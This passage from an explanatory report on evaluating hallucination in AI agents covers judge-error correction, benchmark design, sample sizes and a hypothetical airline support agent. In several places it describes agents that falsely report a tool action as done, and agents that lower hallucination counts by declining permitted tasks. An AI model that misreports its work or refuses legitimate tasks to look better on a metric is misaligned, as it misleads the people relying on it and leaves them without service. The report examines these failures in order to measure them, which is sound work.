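| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

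The check lowers ordinary accuracy for every model. Judging from the scores, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also withheld some right answers, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would make the model look worse. When the prompt states the scoring rule, all four models score higher with the check than without it at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

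Models with the check also score higher when errors are penalized but the models aren't told, so most of the check's advantage comes from penalizing errors at all. Stating the penalty mainly helps models without the check. GPT-5's score without it rises from 0.05 to 0.18, because the model abstains more when told that errors lose points. With the check, stating the penalty adds only 0.02 to 0.05.

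Abstaining is pointless in the column with a stated rule and no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues changed the last step of the check there and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small wins in that column show that a second attempt helps a little, which is a separate finding from the one about abstention.

Under the threshold formula given earlier, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure at a penalty of 3, or more than 90% sure at a penalty of 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, even when given the rule, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

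Kalai and colleagues don't present this as a comparison of the four models, which ran on default settings with no adjustment for cost. They concede that unstated rules are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A test without stated rules could measure whether a model can judge for itself how bad an error would be, though someone would have to put a number on each kind of harm. They also concede that sorting every answer into right, wrong or declined leaves no place for "I would guess that…". The difference between stated rules and real use matters less for a support agent, because its builder can state the penalty in the agent's instructions.

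### Correcting for the judge

Most of these rates depend on a judge, usually another language model. If a judge flags a share *d* of the hallucinations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound claims, and the true hallucination rate is *h*, then

reported rate = *d* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*).

Take a judge that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, and an agent that hallucinates on 20% of its claims (all invented). The judge reports 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%. Someone who knows *d* and *f* can work backwards:

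true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*) = (24% − 10%) / 70% = 20%.

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The uncorrected figure is only four points off in this example, but the same judge distorts comparisons more seriously. If the builder halves the true rate to 10%, the reported rate falls from 24% to 17%, so a 50% reduction looks like 29%. An agent that never hallucinates would still have a reported rate of 10%. If the judge reports 7%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that either chance lowered the reported rate or the judge wrongly flags fewer than 10% of sound claims on this material.

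The correction requires more than the judge's overall agreement with human labels. The three invented judges below each agree with the correct labels on 88% of claims, close to what HalluHard's judge achieved on content. The true rate is 20% in each case.

| Hallucinations caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Agreement with correct labels | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 88% | 12% |
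| 80% | 10% | 88% | 24% |
| 100% | 15% | 88% | 32% |

To estimate *d* and *f* separately, people have to label claims that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the judge in the main example really flags 12% of sound claims instead of 10%, the corrected rate is 17.6%, and if it flags 8%, the corrected rate is 22.2%.

The problem is harder when the judge's errors change with the agent. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. Suppose a new method makes the agent's answers longer but no more accurate, and the judge now catches 60% of hallucinations instead of 80%. The reported rate falls from 24% to 20% even though the agent hallucinates as often as before. An evaluator therefore has to measure *d* and *f* on outputs from both versions of the agent. Using only the old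 version's values would give a corrected rate of 14% for the new one, making the false improvement look larger.

Changing the judge can also shift results. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade several of its tests and reported slightly higher scores, with rankings mostly unchanged. Anyone who compared a July score with a September one would have mistaken the effect of the new judges for an improvement in the model being tested.

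The material a judge sees limits which errors it can catch. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index. For its pass-or-fail criteria, the judge sees the agent's submission but not the external files it cites, and is told to accept citations that are "present, specific, and well-formed". An agent that invents a plausible page reference could pass, whereas HalluHard's judge would have tried to open the source. The correction formula can account for such misses only if the people who estimate *d* open the sources themselves.

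The firm also uses three judges from different companies, to reduce any bias toward a judge's own family of models. Each criterion always goes to the same judge, which decides the verdict alone. This keeps the comparison between agents fair, but it doesn't average out a judge's mistakes on a given criterion.

### Whether the tests measure hallucination at all

Even if a judge made no mistakes, the label it applies might not be the right one. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers for their October 2026 review, and only 23% of them treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as separate problems.

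To see whether this matters, they retested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions. They sorted the models' errors into the semantic illusions and confabulations described earlier, plus a third group for answers that expressed uncertainty.

The seven methods that rely on uncertainty gave, on average, their highest hallucination scores to the third group, which contains no hallucinations by Kim and colleagues' definition. They failed to flag 23% of that group, compared with 34% of the confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. A detection rate pooled across all three groups can therefore be higher than the method's rate on confident errors. Results varied greatly between methods, so these averages are only a rough guide.

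Attempts to fix the errors showed a larger gap. The same seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected around 20% of the confabulations. The same method could therefore look effective on a benchmark containing mostly errors that rephrasing can fix and useless on one containing mostly missing facts. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, most of them without any test of rephrased questions.

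When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. However, these labels apply to questions rather than individual responses. An error counts as uncertain if the model never gets the question right and admits doubt under any of the wordings or instructions tried, even if its answer to the original question was confident and false. Adding the instruction to the set of conditions therefore moved many errors into a different group without changing the model's original answers. If the airline agent confidently and wrongly promises a refund, it doesn't help the passenger that the agent would have expressed doubt under another prompt.

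Kim and colleagues' main recommendation, to report the three groups separately, still seems right. An evaluator who counts harm to users should also report the share of original answers that were both confident and wrong.

### A published rate that moved

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article for *Fortune*, compared archived copies of the launch post.

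| Copy of the launch post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Four other metrics also changed, some in favor of Anthropic's models. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs.

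Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more critical, saying that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions for marketing, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation had "barely any details" about this benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell how many answers account for the change from 4.2% to 2.0%. With 50 items, a single answer would move the rate by two percentage points, while with 5,000 the change would involve 110 answers. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and benchmarks for AI, found late changes unsurprising because the model version, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revise a score.

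OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it gives reason to doubt the precision of the published figures. The gap between the two models' rates changed little, from 8.0 points in the first version to 7.4 in the second, so there is still evidence that Astra did better on this test. The ratio between the rates changed much more, from 2.9 to 4.7. If each rate could be off by two points in either direction, the ratio in the first version could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.5. Both rates also fell by a similar number of points, as they would if the judge produced fewer false alarms, though OpenAI hasn't said that the judge changed.

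OpenAI states in a footnote that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among the model's reasoning settings. Picking the best of several noisy results makes a model look better than it is. If the true hallucination rate is 4% at each of five settings and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point, the lowest of the five results will be about 2.8% on average.

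The 4.2% may be a rate of false claims about Astra's own capabilities, such as "I can send that email for you", rather than of errors about the world. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the "internal hallucination benchmark" under alignment. In that section, OpenAI says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which fits the benchmark's rates of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra, although OpenAI doesn't explicitly connect the two. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, asked about taxation and Python libraries, and its rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra.

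OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports error rates on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It counts both the responses with any error and those that repeat the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which users had already reported errors. Another test asks the model a question that calls for a search but gives it a broken search tool, then counts how often its final message fails to mention the problem. At maximum effort, Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. This may be the most informative comparison for someone building a support agent, because the failure most closely resembles telling a passenger that her refund has gone through after the tool returned an error.

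## Designing a test that can show progress

Suppose the airline adds a verifier to its support agent and wants to know whether the agent now hallucinates less. Even if the judge makes no errors, the hallucination rate can fall for reasons that don't help passengers. The new tasks may be easier, the agent may be using more computation, or it may be turning more people away. A test can rule out these explanations if its designer settles the following points before seeing any results.

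### The definition and the cost of each error

An evaluator who defines hallucination after seeing the results can often find a definition that makes the method look successful. Evaluators should therefore write down in advance what counts as true, what the agent can see, which source to trust when sources conflict, and which total to divide the errors by.

Each kind of error also needs a cost, because the number of hallucinations can fall while the losses from them rise. In a hypothetical test of an airline's agent, adding a verifier reduces wrong statements about lounge hours from 60 to 20 but increases refunds sent to the wrong person from two to four. Total hallucinations fall by 61%, from 62 to 24. If a wrong statement costs the airline $5 and a misdirected refund costs $240, its loss rises from $780 to $1,060.

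In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents and graded each broken rule, such as charging the wrong amount, as low, medium or high in severity. They keep this safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. Their severity weights (0.25, 0.5 and 1) have a similar weakness, since a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, compared with 48 times in the airline example.

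### Tasks that tempt the agent to make things up

For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues reviewed agents' failures on existing tests and identified six situations that often lead to hallucination. They split one of these, a flawed history, into two. The rates below are the shares of test cases in which the model's next action was a clear hallucination.

| Situation | In the refund case (invented) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
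|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | She wants the refund in a currency the tool does not offer | 59.3% | 45.7% |
| An action did not take effect | The refund call ran, but the record is unchanged | 38.5% | 20.5% |
| The instructions are vague or misleading | "Refund my Friday flight", when she has two | 34.8% | 20.3% |
| The history contains repeated actions | The agent has run the same search five times | 34.5% | 32.5% |
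| Someone asks a question the agent cannot answer | "When will my bank show the money?" | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| The history contains flagged errors | An earlier call returned "invalid booking" | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| A pop-up appears | A survey covers the booking page | 0.0% | 15.0% |

These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the differences between the rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. An evaluator who tested only pop-ups would have concluded that GPT-4o never hallucinated. In one of the cases with an unanswerable question, an agent asked a colleague for a list of meeting attendees, and the colleague asked which department had organized the meeting. DeepSeek's model replied "Engineering", which it had no way of knowing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user who had set the task.

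An airline test should also include false premises, such as a passenger citing a clause that doesn't exist, and conflicting sources, such as a help page and a policy with different refund rules. It should pair each impossible task with one the agent can complete, such as a request missing a booking number and the same request with the number included. Otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

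To test how agents handle failing tools, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They also renamed data fields and reworded the instructions. Most models coped well with the failures and the new names, but many completed fewer tasks with the reworded instructions. Because these measures count completed tasks, an evaluator studying hallucination must also record what the agent told the user after a tool failed.

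The answer key needs checking too. If the key is wrong, an agent that correctly refuses a refund can appear to have misreported the policy. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 tasks, and their confidence matched their results better.

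### Worlds in which every fact is known

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, released in May, avoid most disputes over labels by testing models in small worlds that a program controls. They apply the unified definition from the first section in four steps:

1. The program sets up a world and records its complete state. This is the reference world.
2. It shows the model part of that state, for example as a list of objects or a map drawn in text characters.
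3. A fixed rule settles conflicts. If a signpost contradicts what the model can see, what it sees counts as true.
4. The model answers a question that allows only certain forms of answer, and the program compares the answer with the recorded state.

There are 839 questions about rooms on a grid with doors, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about the records of an agent working in a Linux terminal. The table gives the share of questions that two models answered falsely with reasoning switched on.

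| Type of question | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, chess | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, chess | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible now | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| What happened earlier | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |
| Whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.1% | Not tested | 23.1% | 3.4% | Not tested | 39.4% |
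| Several of these combined | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.5 has almost the same overall error rate in the grid and the terminal, but it makes different mistakes in each. In the grid, it mostly mispredicts what an action will do. In the terminal, about 24 of its 31 errors are definite answers when it should have said it couldn't tell. Training it to abstain could remove most of its terminal errors but would do almost nothing in the grid. Someone who tested this training in only one of these worlds would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

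The program controls everything, so the researchers can also change one thing at a time. On one grid level, Opus 4.6 gave false answers 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% of the time with one that accurately explained the rules.

The labels are less certain in the terminal world than in the other two. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions from records of changed files and also judged which of them had a clear answer. The models tested in the terminal world read a record of another agent's work and take no actions themselves.

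Artificial worlds also leave out much of what makes a support agent's work difficult. They have no passengers insisting on refunds or policy clauses open to interpretation, and their fixed answer forms prevent a model from adding an invented citation. *HalluWorld* also counts a wrong chess prediction as a hallucination, though many researchers would call that a reasoning error. A builder can use such worlds to identify which ability a method changes, but needs realistic tasks to test whether passengers benefit.

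### Whole tasks instead of single steps

For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues froze each run just before the agent was likely to hallucinate, saved everything the agent could see, and had each model write only the next action. Every model therefore faces the same situation, and researchers can repeat the test without setting up six software environments.

Each frozen step comes with a history that another agent produced. A test that begins after the refund can't show whether a method would have kept the airline agent from inventing a booking number, or whether it would cause an error ten steps later. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend that future tests use complete runs.

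Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in their grid by having models answer questions either while moving through the rooms or while reading a record of the same route. Moving through the rooms often reduced hallucination in reasoning models, especially on questions about cause and effect, but it could increase errors on memory questions and long tasks. Testing single steps is useful for quick checks during development. To support a claim about an agent, the evaluator should run whole conversations and check every message and tool call, because the last message may look fine even when the agent has sent a refund to the wrong person.

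### The same amount of computation

A verifier uses computation, and extra computation often improves an agent by itself. On Harvey LAB-AA, the test of legal work described in the previous section, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at medium effort and 15.0% at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $2.49 to $6.35. If a builder added a verifier at medium effort and saw the same rise in score at the same cost, the builder could have achieved the same result by changing the effort setting.

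The effect can be much larger. In *HalluWorld*'s chess questions, GPT-5.5 gave false answers 0.3% of the time with reasoning and 48.3% without it. In the terminal, reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and models without reasoning only 256, so Liu and colleagues say the gap between the groups is an upper bound on their difference in ability.

The original agent should therefore get the same compute budget as the new version, including whatever the verifier uses. It can use the extra compute for longer reasoning or for several attempts followed by a vote. Multi-agent debate lost most of its apparent advantage in comparisons like this.

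The evaluator should try more than one way of using the budget, because more work does not always produce better results. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that, on the first version of the test, Claude Sonnet 5 generated roughly 179,000 tokens per task and scored 5.0%, while GLM-5.2 generated roughly 78,000 and scored 7.5%. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing agents' memory systems, recommends plotting quality at several budgets, with a margin of error around the difference between the curves.

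### Success, coverage and hallucinations together

The first version of Harvey LAB-AA had no check for hallucinations. Its successor, version 1.1, combines the quality of the work and its accuracy in one score. The agent gets a folder of case documents and up to 200 turns to produce a memo, a contract markup or a similar document, without internet access. Artificial Analysis then grades the work as follows:

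1. Three models from different companies (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) each decide whether the document meets every criterion on a list of 44 to 90.
2. Another judge lists statements that contradict the case documents, attribute to them something they don't contain, or make specific claims about the case with no basis in the file.
3. A "skeptic" judge rechecks each item on the list. It can dismiss the item, or uphold it as minor or material. Material errors are those that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.
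4. A document with any material hallucination scores zero. Otherwise its score is the share of the three judges who passed it on every criterion.

The results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*.

| Agent and effort | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2, maximum | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
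| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 | $2.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Muse Spark, from Meta, met more criteria than any other agent in the top 15, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task. Its combined score is close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort, which rarely invented anything but missed more criteria. These agents need different fixes, so evaluators should report criteria met and hallucinations separately, along with the combined score.

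The count of hallucinations per task leaves out runs that the agent abandoned or failed to finish. An agent could therefore lower its count by giving up on difficult cases, though its score would fall because those runs score zero. Abandoning an impossible task also scores zero, so the score can't show whether an agent abstains at the right times. The hallucination check also excludes citations to statutes and earlier cases, so it would miss an invented precedent.

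### Repeated success

One run can make an unreliable agent look good. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four similar questions and ran each question six times. They then calculated how often a model would answer a question correctly in four runs out of four, and how often it would get all 16 answers right in four runs of each of the four questions in a family.

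If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six runs, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so the question scores 1/3. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, which means a single mistake in 24 runs lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | Right in one run | Right in four runs of a question | Right in all 16 runs of a family | Right at least once in 16 |
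|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points in a single run and by 29.4 points over 16 runs. If errors were random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would answer correctly in all 16 runs only 70% of the time. Astra does much better than that because most of its mistakes are on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from those it failed only sometimes.

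*Humanity's First Exam* does not measure hallucination in the sense used here. Its questions are single-turn and involve no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. It also counts refusals as failures. Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, but counting those runs as correct would raise its 16-run score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Rabanser and colleagues found similar inconsistency in agents. They ran every task five times and, where possible, set the models to choose the most probable word each time. Agents still succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others, partly because of small numerical differences on busy servers. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes in five give 0.36. Five successes give 1, but so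 do five failures, so the score means little without the success rate.

To find out how many times to run the whole test, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses the approximation

runs per agent = 16 × *s*²/*g*²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next and *g* is the difference to detect. If *s* is 1.5 percentage points, a difference of two points takes 9 runs and a difference of one point takes 36, which matches the numbers in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). These runs can show that a difference on this set of tasks isn't luck. They can't show that it would appear on other tasks.

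### How many tasks

If an agent hallucinates on a fraction *h* of tasks, the chance that it finishes *n* independent tasks without hallucinating is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/*n*. A perfect result on 100 tasks is therefore compatible with a hallucination rate of up to about 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a hallucination.

Comparing two agents takes more tasks than most people expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

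7.85 × [*h*₁(1 − *h*₁) + *h*₂(1 − *h*₂)] / (*h*₁ − *h*₂)²

tasks. Telling 4% from 2% takes 7.85 × 0.058/0.0004, or roughly 1,140 tasks per agent, while telling 20% from 10% takes about 200. On 120 tasks, agents with rates of 4% and 2% would hallucinate on about five and two tasks, and chance could easily reverse the order. For the same reason, the gap between the top two scores on Harvey LAB-AA, 20.8% and 15.0%, is only about 1.2 times its standard error if we treat each task as a simple pass or fail.

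A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a method has no effect, as *BudgetBench* points out. The test may have been too small to detect one.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose a verifier removes the hallucination on 2.4% of tasks and causes a new one on 0.4%, so the rate falls from 4% to 2%. About 550 tasks are then enough, because only the tasks on which the versions differ provide evidence about the verifier's effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks that only one version passes with the number that only the other passes.

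These calculations assume independent tasks, but claims within one conversation are not independent. If the airline agent misreads the delay rule, every later statement about the refund may be wrong. The earlier formula for the effective number of voters also applies to claims. At a correlation of 0.2, the 20 claims in a conversation give about as much information as 4.2 independent ones, so 2,000 claims from 100 such conversations give about as much as 417. Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the reported margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

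Repeated runs and reworded questions also provide less information than the same number of separate tasks. If the results of any two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, running 100 tasks ten times each provides about as much information as running 182 separate tasks once. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biology agents, runs each task three times, averages the three results, and calculates the margin of error from those averages. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break European law, has 600 requests based on 60 originals, so it widens its margins of error to allow for the overlap.

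### New domains and fresh questions

A test built only from an agent's known failures can show improvement when the agent hasn't improved. Suppose an agent hallucinates half the time on each of 200 tasks. A builder runs them all once, keeps the 100 that went wrong, adds a verifier and runs those again. About 50 now go right even if the verifier does nothing. Rerunning the original agent on the same 100 tasks would expose this, since it would also get about 50 right.

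Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of a small group of models had failed, so the scores don't represent performance on everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the selection gives most of the models little direct advantage or disadvantage.

Developers may also tune an agent to a published test, or train a model on its questions. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. The public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, so there was no sign that models had memorized the public questions. If an evaluator replaces questions, both versions of the agent have to answer the new set.

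Testing on new questions from the same airline can't show that a method works in other domains. The classifier that detected false reports of success lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), even the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty or the judge. Rabanser and colleagues suggest tests that generate new variants each time, with different field names and faults. To claim that a method works in general, a builder should also keep one whole domain out of development and test on it only at the end.

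### Reading a results table

In this hypothetical test, agents A and B are both derived from the same original agent. All three attempt 1,000 tasks that can be completed and 200 that cannot, for which the right response is to decline or ask for information. If an agent hallucinates during a task, that task counts only as a hallucination. The figures are averages over four runs, and the original agent had the same budget as B.

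| | Original | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a hallucination (share of all 1,200) | 15.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Possible tasks completed correctly | 800 | 400 | 850 |
| Possible tasks declined | 50 | 525 | 50 |
| Possible tasks with a hallucination | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Possible tasks that failed in other ways | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Hallucinations as a share of possible tasks attempted | 10.5% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
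| Impossible tasks with a hallucination | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Irreversible errors, such as a refund to a stranger | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Possible tasks completed correctly in all four runs | 62% | 4% | 71% |
| Cost per task | $0.40 | $0.24 | $0.40 |
| Hallucination rate on 600 hotel-booking tasks | 16% | 8% | 13% |

On the first line, both new agents halved the hallucination rate, a reduction of 7.5 points. With 1,200 tasks, the margin of error on that reduction is at most about 2.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

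The next two lines show that they did it in different ways. Agent A completes half as many possible tasks as the original and declines more than half of the possible tasks. Agent B completes 50 more than the original and declines no more often.

A has slightly fewer hallucinations than B on possible tasks, and fewer failures of other kinds, but only because it attempts half as many tasks. It hallucinates on 10.5% of the tasks it attempts, the same rate as the original, so it has not learned which tasks it would get wrong. B's rate on the tasks it attempts has fallen to 6.3%.

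A is right to refuse impossible tasks, and it makes half as many errors on them as the original. B makes even fewer, but it seldom refuses a possible task, so it must be telling the two kinds apart.

A also makes half as many irreversible errors, again because it acts half as often. B's drop from 24 to 20 could easily be chance. If the airline is mainly worried about refunds to strangers, it still needs a check on booking numbers before it uses B.

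A completes only 4% of possible tasks in all four runs, because it declines different tasks each time. A passenger who was turned away could get her refund by asking again. If A had declined the same difficult tasks every time, this figure would be much higher.

A costs less per task because it often stops early, but it costs $0.72 per correctly completed task, compared with $0.60 for the original and $0.56 for B.

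On hotel bookings, A again halves the hallucination rate, because declining half of all tasks at random has that effect in any domain. B's rate is 13%, compared with 16% for the original, but with 600 tasks that difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The airline can use B on its own flights, but a hotel would need a larger test before using it.
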